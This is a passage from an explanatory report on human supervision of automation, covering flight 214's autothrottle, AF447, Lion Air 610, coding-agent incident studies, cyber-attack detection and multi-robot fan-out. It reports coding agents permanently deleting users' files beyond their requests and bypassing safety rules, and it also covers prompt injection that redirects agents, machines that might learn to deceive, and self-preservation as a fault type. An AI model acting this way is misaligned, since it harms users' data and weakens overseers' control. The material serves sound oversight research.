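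The autothrottle's mode also depended on the two pilots' flight directors, display aids that show where to point the nose. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, which could have saved the aircraft. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off on visual approaches and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. The two pilots later said they had done this, but the flight recorder showed that the instructor's had stayed on. The NTSB found that if both had been off together, even briefly, the autothrottle would have maintained 137 knots.

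Like the trainee, other pilots did not fully understand the autothrottle. Investigators asked other Asiana instructors what it would do after a similar series of actions. Two answered correctly, one did not know, and another believed that it would stay in speed mode and move the levers forward again. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 did not learn that HOLD lacked low-speed protection until Boeing updated its manual in 2012. FlightGlobal reports that a US government test pilot flying the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he did not understand this feature.

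The confusing autothrottle was only one cause of the crash. The NTSB's statement of probable cause also includes the badly managed descent, the poor monitoring of airspeed and the delay in abandoning the landing. It lists the complexity of the automatic systems, their inadequate description in manuals and training, and fatigue as contributing factors. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that Boeing's test pilots also struggled in a simulator to stabilise the approach from the height and speed at which the crew began its last five miles. The falling airspeed was, however, visible to the crew on the instruments.

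But the faulty mental model also helps explain why the pilots did not look at their airspeed. William Bramble, one of the NTSB investigators, told a safety conference that the instructor failed to detect the low speed for about 17 seconds and the trainee for at least 24, according to AeroSafety World. Bramble said that their belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed had influenced what they paid attention to. The misunderstanding led the trainee to leave the engines at idle, and it also made the airspeed display, which would have revealed the mistake, seem less important.

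All of this happened with traditional automation. The autothrottle followed fixed rules, and an engineer could look up every one of them.

### When behaviour is learned instead of programmed

Many autonomous systems learn at least some of their behaviour from data. Designers do not write a rule for each situation, so there may be no equivalent of HOLD to display. A driverless car might leave more room for cyclists at dusk without having a "cautious" setting that anyone could switch on or read. Its makers could add a program that describes what the car seems to be doing, but the description would be an interpretation and might be wrong.

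The same instruction may also lead to different actions. Many trained systems give the same output for exactly the same input, but in practice the operator cannot repeat the input exactly, because it also includes camera images, earlier messages or the contents of a folder. Two searches of the same stretch of coast may look identical to the operator even though the aircraft's software receives different input. Randomness in language models adds to the uncertainty.

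Watching a software agent can give an operator wrong expectations about what it will do next. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a coding agent that had moved files to the trash earlier in a session, which is easy to reverse. Later, when a command to move some folders failed, the agent permanently deleted the originals, and the user lost five project directories that had no backup. The agent's earlier behaviour gave the user little reason to expect this, and the deletion did not require a change of mode.

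Updates can also make an operator's past experience with a system less useful. Suppose the operator of the search aircraft has watched 100 detours, all of them sound. If each detour had a 3% chance of being unsound, 100 sound detours in a row would occur only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The operator can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate of unsound detours is below 3%, as long as future flights resemble past ones. If an update then changes how the aircraft chooses its detours, the 100 detours made under the old software may be weak evidence of how the aircraft will now behave.

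Updates to programmed machines can also surprise operators, but engineers can describe a rule change, and operators can then correct one part of their mental model, as the simulator instructor did after reading Boeing's revised manual. Retraining a learned system can alter its behaviour in situations the developers were not trying to change. They can report how the new version performed on their tests, but they cannot list everything it will do differently. It is unclear how often this misleads operators in practice, and it probably depends on how much each update changes.

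### Misjudging cars and software agents

Cars already have enough modes to confuse their drivers. De Winter and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers can have difficulty telling which functions, such as lane keeping or emergency braking, are active. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) points out that a car's official level of automation is of limited use to its driver, because the level in operation rises and falls as features engage and disengage. The driving simulation in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) has a parallel with flight 214, because drivers were slow to look at the speedometer while the automation was driving. Drivers can reasonably look at the speedometer less when the car is controlling its speed, but doing so is risky if they wrongly believe that it is.

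Drivers who know which mode the automation is in may still have to notice when it reaches its limits. In the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated drive included a silent failure that put the car on course for a side collision with a motorcycle.

Evidence of misjudgement is more direct for software agents. Yan searched public problem reports about three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent's action or state differed from what its user expected. Yan sorted the episodes by the gap between the limit the user relied on and the one the software enforced.

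| Gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user could not see what a control covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded when the agent opened files with one tool, but not when it edited them through typed commands |
| The user did not know about a capability | 5 | An agent put the user's sign-in email address into records of code changes |
| The user treated a written request as an enforced rule | 5 | An agent deleted thousands of current notes after a request to delete only old ones and show them first |
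| A control failed although the user had understood it correctly | 3 | An agent twice deleted a branch of a project although the tool listed rules against this as active |

Most of these episodes resemble mode confusion in a cockpit more than the unpredictability of a trained model. In one, a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing silently switched off a user's permission settings for three days, while the product's own diagnostic check reported no problem. Conversely, one agent was visibly set to "full access", but a hidden policy blocked deletions that the user had authorised.

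The learned and programmed parts can also interact. In the case of the safety rules that failed to load, the rules worked as their designers intended, but the agent followed the product's instruction to prefer typed commands, and these commands bypassed the rules. The user would have needed to understand how the rules loaded and predict how the agent would go about its work. A software agent can therefore combine learned behaviour with the old problem of modes.

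Yan's counts do not show how often such failures happen, because Yan chose well-documented cases. Yan also coded them alone, without a check on the consistency of the coding. In 16 episodes, users noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. There were no episodes in which users noticed it before the action began, but this is less surprising given that Yan included only episodes with real consequences. That rule would leave out most cases in which a user read a proposed command, saw the danger and refused it.

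Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The survey relied on self-reports. In it, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% had doubts about the actions that agents claimed to be taking, so at least 41 of the 115 must have reported both. Some may have meant that they understood the changes they could inspect but not the work behind them, as several interviewees did. Almost half the interviewees said they had only partial understanding or none.

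This uncertainty matters when an agent asks for permission to act. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent then did something other than what they expected. Approval is therefore poor evidence that a user understood what the agent would do.

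### Goals instead of settings

An autonomous system might spare its operator these problems by accepting goals instead of settings. The trainee on flight 214 wanted to descend to the runway and arrive at 137 knots. To do this, he had to use an altitude selector, a pitch mode, an autothrottle and two flight directors, and he made mistakes with their interactions. A more capable machine could have taken the goal itself, chosen the settings and changed them as the approach developed. Such a machine could be much simpler than a Boeing 777 in terms of how much the operator must set and remember.

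There is some evidence that handing over details to a machine can leave people better informed. De Winter and colleagues point to several experiments in which automated driving improved drivers' situation awareness, provided that the drivers had a reason to stay attentive. They suggest this is probably because drivers who don't have to steer can pay more attention to the road. A machine with many internal states need not burden its operator if the operator's decisions don't depend on those states.

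An operator can enter a goal without knowing whether the machine is acting on it. The trainee entered a target speed of 137 knots and the aircraft accepted it, but the autothrottle was not working to achieve it. A more autonomous aircraft might avoid that failure, but its operator would still need to know which goals were active, which took priority and what limits applied. That is less to track than a full set of switches, but it can be harder to see.

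Goals stated in ordinary language are also easy to misread. The user who lost thousands of notes had asked the agent, in effect, to leave recent files alone and show the old ones before deleting them. The request had no punctuation, and a commenter pointed out that it could be misread. A switch marked "ask before deleting" would have required the user to learn one more setting, but it would have been less ambiguous.

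New users run into similar problems. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried two agent systems while thinking aloud. The study identified five barriers, including a mismatch between users' mental models and the agents, which it linked partly to hidden plans and boundaries. Users did not have to configure each step, but they still needed some idea of what the agent would do and where it would stop.

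Simpler rules may not solve this either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules based on consequences, such as spending money or deleting files. People could allow each consequence, forbid it or have the agent ask each time. Other participants approved every action individually or left approval to an AI model. Salerno and colleagues report that, among the 113 participants, the user-written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had chosen "ask" for most of the rules, so they still had to decide as each action came up, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

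A system that takes goals can reduce the operator's routine work but make it harder to work out what happened when the result is wrong. This trade-off is most favourable when the operator can check the result and easily reverse it. If an agent deletes a project branch that has a copy elsewhere, its user may lose a few minutes, whereas the crew of flight 214 had too little height and speed left to recover.

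## Telling sensor faults, cyber attacks and intended behaviour apart

The autothrottle on flight 214 was working and nobody was interfering with it, but an operator who sees a machine behave unexpectedly does not know at first whether either is true. A failed sensor, a wrong mode, an attack and a sound decision by the machine can look the same from the control room, but they call for different responses.

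### Four explanations for one turn

The third search aircraft has turned inland, smoothly and without an alarm. To work out why, its operator can start from how often each cause makes an aircraft leave its route. Suppose sensor faults account for 60% of departures, mode errors for 20%, attacks for 5% and detours chosen by the aircraft for 15%. The operator then has to consider how likely each cause is to produce a smooth turn with no alarm. A failing sensor usually sets off an alarm or makes the aircraft wander, so it might produce such a turn only one time in ten. An attacker who wants to take the aircraft unnoticed would try to produce one.

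Bayes' rule combines the two judgements by multiplying the prior probability of each explanation by the likelihood of the evidence if that explanation is true, then dividing each product by the sum of the products. The figures here are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a smooth, silent turn | Product | Posterior | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.21 | Switch to another sensor |
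| Mode error | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.21 | Correct the setting |
| Attack | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.16 | Stop using satellite navigation |
| Deliberate re-route | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.42 | Leave the aircraft alone |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.285 | 1.00 | |

A deliberate re-route is now the most likely explanation, but its probability is still below 50%. The probability of an attack has risen from very low to about one in six.

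Information theory measures this kind of uncertainty in bits, calculated by multiplying each probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adding the results. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and four equally likely explanations have 2. The operator here faces about 1.89 bits. If the aircraft cannot choose a detour, a re-route is no longer a possible explanation, the other three probabilities rise to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27, and the uncertainty falls to about 1.57 bits. That is very close to the maximum for three explanations (1.58 bits), so the operator of the traditional machine also has little information about which explanation is correct.

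More autonomy can reduce the operator's uncertainty. Suppose the aircraft chose its own detours so often that they made up 90% of departures, with the other causes in the same proportions as before. A smooth turn would then leave only 0.22 bits of uncertainty, because the operator could be 97% sure that the aircraft had chosen it. This would make the operator's job easier, but an attacker could also deceive the operator more easily, because the calculated probability of an attack after a smooth turn would be 0.7%.

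Operators also have to weigh how bad each mistake would be. Suppose losing the aircraft to an attacker is 20 times as bad as calling off a sound detour. Leaving faults and mode errors aside, ignoring the turn then has an expected loss of 0.16 × 20, or 3.2, against 0.42 for a recall. The operator should therefore recall the aircraft even though it has probably made a sensible choice. This policy would call off more than two sound detours for every attack stopped, and lose much of the benefit of having an aircraft that can choose. The recall may also fail, because an aircraft with a false position could follow the order perfectly and still fly to the wrong place.

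### Two crews with a failed sensor

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

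The pilots knew something was wrong with the airspeed readings, and one soon said that they had lost the speeds. They could still read the aircraft's pitch, engine thrust and altitude. That was enough for the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to hold a known pitch and thrust, but they did not follow it. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.

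No message gave the blocked probes or the disagreement between the measured speeds as the reason for the disconnection, and no cockpit instrument showed the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped even though the stall had become worse, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who did not know that very low speed readings silenced the warning could easily think the situation had improved when it stopped, and then stop lowering the nose when it returned.

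The ice made the airspeed readings wrong for only about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. After the sensor fault cleared, the crew had to deal with a stalled aircraft and misleading evidence.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. According to the 2019 final report of the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the aircraft's replacement angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS, a program that relied on that sensor alone, repeatedly moved the tail surface to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

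The crew could see that the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. They could feel the nose going down and the captain's control column shaking, which warns of a stall. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on their aircraft. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so they had no reason to think of it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the true explanation had a prior probability of zero, which no evidence could raise.

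The sensor was faulty, and the software responded to its reading as the engineers intended. The event was therefore both a fault and intended behaviour, so the four separate rows for the search aircraft are a simplification. Similarly, a false position signal could lead an aircraft to choose a detour that would be sensible if the signal were true.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They did not know about MCAS either, but the captain used two switches to cut off the motor that moved the tail surface, and they continued to Jakarta. Their written report mentioned the disagreeing instruments but left out the shaking column and the switches, so the next crew had less information. The earlier crew survived without a correct diagnosis because one response dealt with several possible causes. The procedure for unreliable airspeed likewise works whether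 the cause is ice, an insect or a broken wire.

An operator of an autonomous aircraft may have fewer responses of this kind. Switching off the automation is often a safe response to a fault, but it is a poor one when the automation has made a good decision, and the aircraft may need the same software to stay in the air. Both accidents involved traditional automation, which could not make its own choices. The crews therefore had fewer possible explanations to consider, but this did not prevent the accidents.

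### Do intelligent machines have new kinds of fault?

Atkinson (2015) argues in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* that autonomous machines will also fail in ways that someone familiar only with autopilots would not expect. A machine that decides what to do next has too many possible plans to examine them all, so it must accept a good-enough choice with limited time, information and computing power. Atkinson conjectures that working within these limits is a principal source of faults that other automation does not have, and compares some of these faults to human mental disorders.

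Several of Atkinson's examples could occur on the search aircraft:

| Fault | How it arises | What the operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder of attention | New goals keep diverting computing power from the main task | A slow, patchy search |
| Compromised intent | An explicit goal conflicts with a default rule, and the machine relaxes the rule | A descent below the safe height for a closer look |
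| Indifference | The machine ranks the operator's goal too low and drops it | No response to an order |
| Self-preservation | An internal goal of staying intact outweighs a command | A refusal to land in rough ground |
| Solipsism | The machine gives its own inferences more weight than its sensors | A long search of a bay that the camera shows to be empty |

Atkinson supports the argument with reasoning and examples, such as HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but reports no experiment. One way to test the argument is to look for the same faults in machines that do not make choices. In 1997 the computer on the Mars Pathfinder lander kept restarting because a low-priority task was blocking an important one, which is a disorder of attention in a conventional program. The autothrottle on flight 214 accepted a target speed but did not act on it, which would have looked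 to the crew much like indifference. MCAS kept working against the pilots' corrections, as a machine with its own goal might.

So most of the symptoms are familiar even where the mechanism is new, which makes the operator's task harder. A new fault with a distinctive symptom would be easy to recognise after the first few cases, but one that looks like a lost radio link gives the operator another possible explanation and no evidence to distinguish it from the others. There may also be nothing to repair. Engineers could replace the angle-of-attack sensor on the 737, but a drone that ranked two goals badly in one unusual situation may pass every test on the ground.

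Atkinson's argument is most convincing on attacks. An attacker can mislead an ordinary autopilot only by falsifying its signals or altering its code. Atkinson warned that a machine that weighs reasons before changing its beliefs could also be persuaded of something false, and that an attacker who shaped its beliefs could cause all the goal-related faults as well. This was speculative in 2015, but software agents that read and act on ordinary language have since made it a practical problem.

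The claim that such faults are "not seen in other types of automation" is therefore too strong as a description of what operators see, but it is right about at least one route of attack. Atkinson also asks how to tell a machine's mistake from a lie, given that some machines may learn to deceive because deception works. An operator who takes this possibility seriously has to doubt the aircraft's explanation of why it turned.

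### Suspicion

Most research on how people judge machines concerns trust. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) reviewed work from several fields in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* and argued that suspicion is different from trust. They define it as uncertainty, extra mental activity such as thinking up alternative explanations, and a perception that somebody may intend harm, all occurring at once. An operator puzzled by the turn inland is uncertain, but becomes suspicious only when they also start to list possible causes and wonder whether somebody caused it deliberately.

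Suspicion also differs from distrust. Suspicious people suspend judgement while they collect information, whereas people who distrust a machine have already made up their minds (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017, *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*). Bobko and colleagues propose that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can set it off. Researchers can measure suspicion with a questionnaire of 20 statements, such as "I was on my guard when interacting with this entity", which people rate from 1 to 5.

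Calhoun and colleagues use the theory to make two predictions that matter for autonomy. The first is that a machine that performs consistently will arouse little suspicion, even if it is consistently bad, because people know what to expect. An autonomous aircraft that makes varied but sound choices might then look suspicious when nothing is wrong. The second is that busy people will be less suspicious, because generating explanations takes mental effort that another task may already be using. If both predictions hold, an operator with time to spare might suspect a healthy aircraft, and one who is watching four aircraft might not suspect that one has been stolen.

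In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) applied the theory to an uncrewed ground vehicle. Thirty-two air force officers each worked through eight simulated missions with a "sentinel", a program that raised an alert when it detected a cyber attack. The sentinel raised a false alarm in some missions and missed a real attack in others.

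The officers handled false alarms very well, and 95.3% of their responses were highly desirable. They had more difficulty when the system missed an attack. Even without an alert, they grew more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and their decisions varied widely. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliant on the system. These two groups may overlap, so between 22% and 39% of the responses to a missed attack were poor.

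An alert raised suspicion only when an attack accompanied it. This is encouraging because it suggests that the officers checked the alert against the vehicle's behaviour instead of just believing it. Gay's dissertation on the same research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, describes alerts as prompting a wider search that could lead to suspicion.

Across the missions, greater suspicion was associated with worse performance. The attacks could explain this link, because they made the officers suspicious and also made the missions harder, so the result doesn't show that operators should be less suspicious. The effect on speed is also uncertain. The article associates suspicion with slower responses to missed attacks, but the dissertation's summary reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that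 more suspicious officers were faster.

An operator who never suspects an attack may still do damage. *Scenario-Based Human Factors Modelling of Safety-Security Escalation in Critical Socio-Technical Systems* (Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an attacker delays the display in a rail signalling centre. The signaller, who is busy and has only ambiguous feedback, relies on what the display would normally show and confirms a route that conflicts with another train's. The case is a model with no participants and concerns traditional automation, but it illustrates a problem that safety analyses often miss, namely that engineers may count a human check as a reliable barrier when the attack has already weakened it.

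### Checking the map against the camera

If an attacker has falsified an aircraft's position, the operator needs evidence the attacker has not tampered with, such as the view from a downward-facing camera. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could detect spoofed drones by comparing the camera's view with each drone's reported position on a map.

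The 36 participants supervised three simulated drones in one 18-minute session and six in another, while counting road intersections in the pictures the drones sent back. When an attack began, the drone turned at least 30 degrees off course, but the map showed only the false position its receiver reported. A warning followed 10 to 20 seconds later. Each person received 15 warnings, seven of which were false.

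Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms after only a tutorial and a practice session. Supervising six drones instead of three did not significantly reduce their accuracy, although their drones took much more damage from hazards on the map. Participants with more video game experience did better. Participants who took longer over their checks were right less often (a correlation of −0.375), perhaps because they hesitated over the hardest cases.

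Operators' error rates varied somewhat with the landmarks they used to check the UAV's location. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, analysed 641 of these checks. Operators compared road patterns in 59.3% of them and were wrong in 15.0% of those checks. The error rate was 20.4% when they looked at changes in terrain, such as a coastline, and 19.3% when they looked for distinctive buildings. Zhu and colleagues also modelled the sequence of operators' actions and found two dominant strategies, which did not differ significantly in accuracy.

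The same check would help the operator of the search aircraft. Suppose the operator is as accurate as Zhu's participants, so that they report a mismatch 78% of the time when the position is false and 16% of the time when it is true. Suppose also that the possible sensor fault is in the navigation receiver. The probabilities from the first example then change as follows:

| Explanation | Before the check | After reporting a mismatch | After reporting a match |
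|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Mode error | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Attack | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Deliberate re-route | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The camera is a good way to check whether the aircraft's estimate of its position is correct. If it is, the turn was probably intended or the result of a mode error. If it is not, a fault or an attack is more likely. The camera cannot distinguish a broken receiver from a spoofed one, because both give a wrong position. To tell them apart, the operator would need other evidence, such as whether nearby aircraft have the same error.

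Zhu's participants had an easier task than this operator. A warning prompted them, and they had to decide only whether a drone was under attack. No drone in the experiment left its route because its software had selected a better course of action. The results therefore show that people can detect a false position, but not how well they would do if drones often left their routes for legitimate reasons.

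### When no alarm sounds

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had 30 student pilots fly a simulated light aircraft and falsified its navigation displays without warning on three flights. On one, false distances and headings led the pilot towards the wrong airport. On another, a false speed and heading led the pilot towards the wrong runway in poor visibility. On the third, the displayed speed dropped to zero shortly after take-off.

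All the pilots appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond, pilots with a private licence 47 seconds, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating 42 seconds. The more experienced pilots also had fewer bad outcomes, such as flying off course or losing control, and were more likely to radio for help when unsure. But pilots who responded faster did not always diagnose the problem correctly. At every level of experience, pilots tended to look for evidence that supported their first idea. Only one analyst coded this behaviour, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

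Experience made no significant difference to workload, measured with an adapted TLX. The researchers describe the workload as relatively low and suggest that the low stakes of a simulator may explain it. These findings fit the weak link between workload and performance in other studies, since a pilot who is confident in the wrong explanation may not feel overworked.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the study. First, the researchers report a highly significant effect of experience on response time, but they give a critical value of 7.71 for the test, when a comparison of 30 pilots in three groups would have one of about 3.35. They seem to have run the test on something other than the 30 individual times. Second, they falsified the indicated airspeed on two of the flights. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, as flight 447 did, and false satellite signals would not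 change it, so a pilot who saw it fall to zero had good reason to blame the instrument. The pilots' failure to think of spoofing is more informative on the flight where only the navigation data were false.

Pilots have good reason to suspect a failed instrument first, since faults are much more common than attacks and their training prepares them for faults. Changing their minds is the difficult part. An attacker can choose false data that fit an innocent explanation, whereas a broken sensor often produces an impossible reading. In the worked example, the probability of an attack rose because a smooth turn was unlikely after a sensor fault. An attacker who knew how sensors fail could imitate a fault and remove that clue.

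Operators of uncrewed aircraft are not obviously better at this. In *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Stutts, 2020), aviators, gamers and people who were neither controlled several simulated aircraft from one control station. All three groups took significantly longer to respond to cyber events, and the people who were neither aviators nor gamers performed worst. Task load affected how accurately participants responded, which agrees with the prediction that busy people are less able to be suspicious, but Zhu's participants were similarly accurate with three and six drones. The warnings in Zhu's experiment may explain the difference, because they showed even busy operators where to look.

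### Rare attacks

Attacks are much rarer in real operations than in experiments, so an operator who judges that a drone is under attack is more likely to be wrong. In Zhu's experiment, about half the warnings were real, and roughly 85% of the drones that participants judged to be under attack really were. If only one warning in 100 were real and people kept the same accuracy, the figure would be about 5%. The operator would abandon about 20 healthy missions for each real attack detected, and would probably soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

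People may also become less accurate when attacks are rare. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 people watched simulated network traffic for 40 minutes and pressed a key when an address and port number matched an earlier entry. They detected an average of 83% of matches when a fifth of the updates contained one and 72% when a twentieth did. Detection was 56% when matches were rare and updates were fast. It also declined over the session, from 80% in the first ten minutes to 69% in the last ten.

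These averages are imprecise because each condition had six people, and matching numbers by a known rule is simpler than diagnosing an aircraft. But participants still reported a high workload, and the researchers point out that real attacks are probably far rarer than one update in 20. They warn that attackers could exploit this by deceiving the person instead of the machine. Flooding a defender with harmless events that look like attacks would speed up the display and make the real signals rarer.

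An autonomous machine could make the problem worse in the same way without an attacker. Each justified detour is an unexpected event that the operator has to check and dismiss. If the search aircraft make 50 such detours for every attack, the operator may get used to finding nothing wrong.

### Software agents that somebody else has redirected

An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages, emails and files that a software agent reads as part of its work. If the agent follows those instructions, it acts for the attacker with whatever permissions its user has given it. The agent is still reading text and acting on it as usual, with no sensor fault or change to its program.

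People seldom notice when an agent has been compromised. *"Are You Sure?"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people worked with compromised agents in nine settings, including health care and software development. Only 8.6% perceived the deception. Experts were more susceptible than non-experts in some settings, and participants who were aware of the risks in general often did not act on that awareness.

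This is far below the 78% of attacks that Zhu's participants detected, but the two figures measure different things. The drone operators knew that attacks would occur, received a warning about each one and had a camera with which to check it. Agent users usually have none of these. Researchers would also need to measure how often people suspect an agent that nobody has tampered with, to know whether users are poor at telling a redirected agent from a sound one or simply never consider the possibility. Gay and colleagues observed both kinds of error in their experiment, and the officers were much better at rejecting false alarms than at catching missed attacks.

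The user also has weaker evidence, because an agent typically reports on its own work, and an attacker who can redirect the work may be able to influence the report. Most practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed already had doubts about such reports. A record of the agent's actions kept by separate software would give the user an independent check, as the camera does for a drone, provided that somebody reads it.

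Even a user who spots a strange action may not be able to explain it. No attacker was involved when the agent in Yan's study deleted its user's projects, but an attack would have looked much the same to the user. After an ordinary mistake, the user can restore the files and give clearer instructions, but after an attack they also have to find the planted text, change any passwords the agent could reach and check everything else it did that day.

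## Attentional overload when one person supervises several machines

While an operator checks a suspicious aircraft or software agent, the other machines they supervise keep running. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, observed that more autonomy can give a robot's operator free time, and that the trend was to use this time to manage more robots.

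### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the interaction is thinking, and an observer cannot easily tell when it starts.

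Suppose a search aircraft can fly for 120 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. The whole cycle lasts 150 seconds, so the aircraft takes up 30/150, or a fifth, of the operator's time. Five such aircraft take up all of it. In general, a machine's share of the operator's time is its interaction time divided by the length of the cycle, and fan-out is one divided by that share:

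fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

For the search aircraft this gives 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. The "plus one" is the aircraft the operator is helping while the other four fly unattended.

If better software doubles the neglect time to 240 seconds, fan-out rises from five to nine. Each aircraft then needs 11% of the operator's time instead of 20%, but if a manager assigns nine aircraft, the operator is as busy as before and has four more to track.

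The two times also affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot instructed in formal logic, which might work alone for much longer but could take so long to instruct that the operator would be worse off. Neglect time also depends on the operator, because people who do not trust a robot step in sooner. If an aircraft's unexplained detours worry its operator, its fan-out will therefore be lower in practice than its engineers calculate from its flying ability.

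Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for attention. It may wait because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Either way it is performing badly, so they add the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

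If each search aircraft waits 30 seconds for help, the estimate is 120 ÷ 60 + 1 = 3. The operator can manage two fewer aircraft than without the wait, although the aircraft are no less capable. Cummings and Mitchell present even this lower figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

### When requests arrive together

The simple formula assumes that the machines are identical and independent, that the operator notices every problem immediately, and that no machine has to wait. If five aircraft need help at the same moment, the operator reaches the last one after 120 seconds, and the average wait is 60 seconds. Such a pile-up would happen only once if every cycle lasted exactly 150 seconds, because the aircraft would then need help one at a time. But real times vary, so requests keep bunching up.

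The table shows a standard queueing calculation for this case. Both times vary randomly (with exponential distributions) around the same averages of 120 and 30 seconds, and the operator always helps the aircraft that has waited longest.

| Aircraft | Time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Aircraft working normally, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds | 2.8 |
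| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds | 3.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 152 seconds | 4.0 |

With five aircraft, the average wait for the operator's help is longer than the help takes, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. Doubling the number of aircraft to ten adds less than one working aircraft. The waiting time depends on how many aircraft there are, so engineers cannot use a waiting time measured with one machine to work out the right number of aircraft.

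Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, the operator would reach that limit at about four aircraft, not five.

Olsen and Goodrich expected performance to level off as an operator gets more robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a study of simulated search robots found such a plateau at about eight robots, though some other tasks seem to have none. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which operators performed significantly worse with 16 simulated missiles than with 8 or 12. These figures come from different tasks with different interaction times, so they are not evidence of a fixed human limit.

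Researchers still use average times to decide how many machines to give one person. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, divides the average interval between interactions by the average length of an interaction, much as Olsen and Wood do in *Fan-out*. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and interactions lasted from 5 seconds for a take-off to 51 seconds for planning a new route. This method gives a fleet of roughly 9 to 12 drones. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of a single robot that a person shared by ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages do not set a maximum for how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot might wait.

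An operator can sometimes handle a burst of requests by giving one command to many machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) recommends this as a way to raise fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise. For example, an operator supervising four search aircraft can order them all home at once if a storm approaches. This works when the machines share a problem and a solution, but it doesn't help the operator work out why one aircraft turned inland.

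### Problems the operator does not notice

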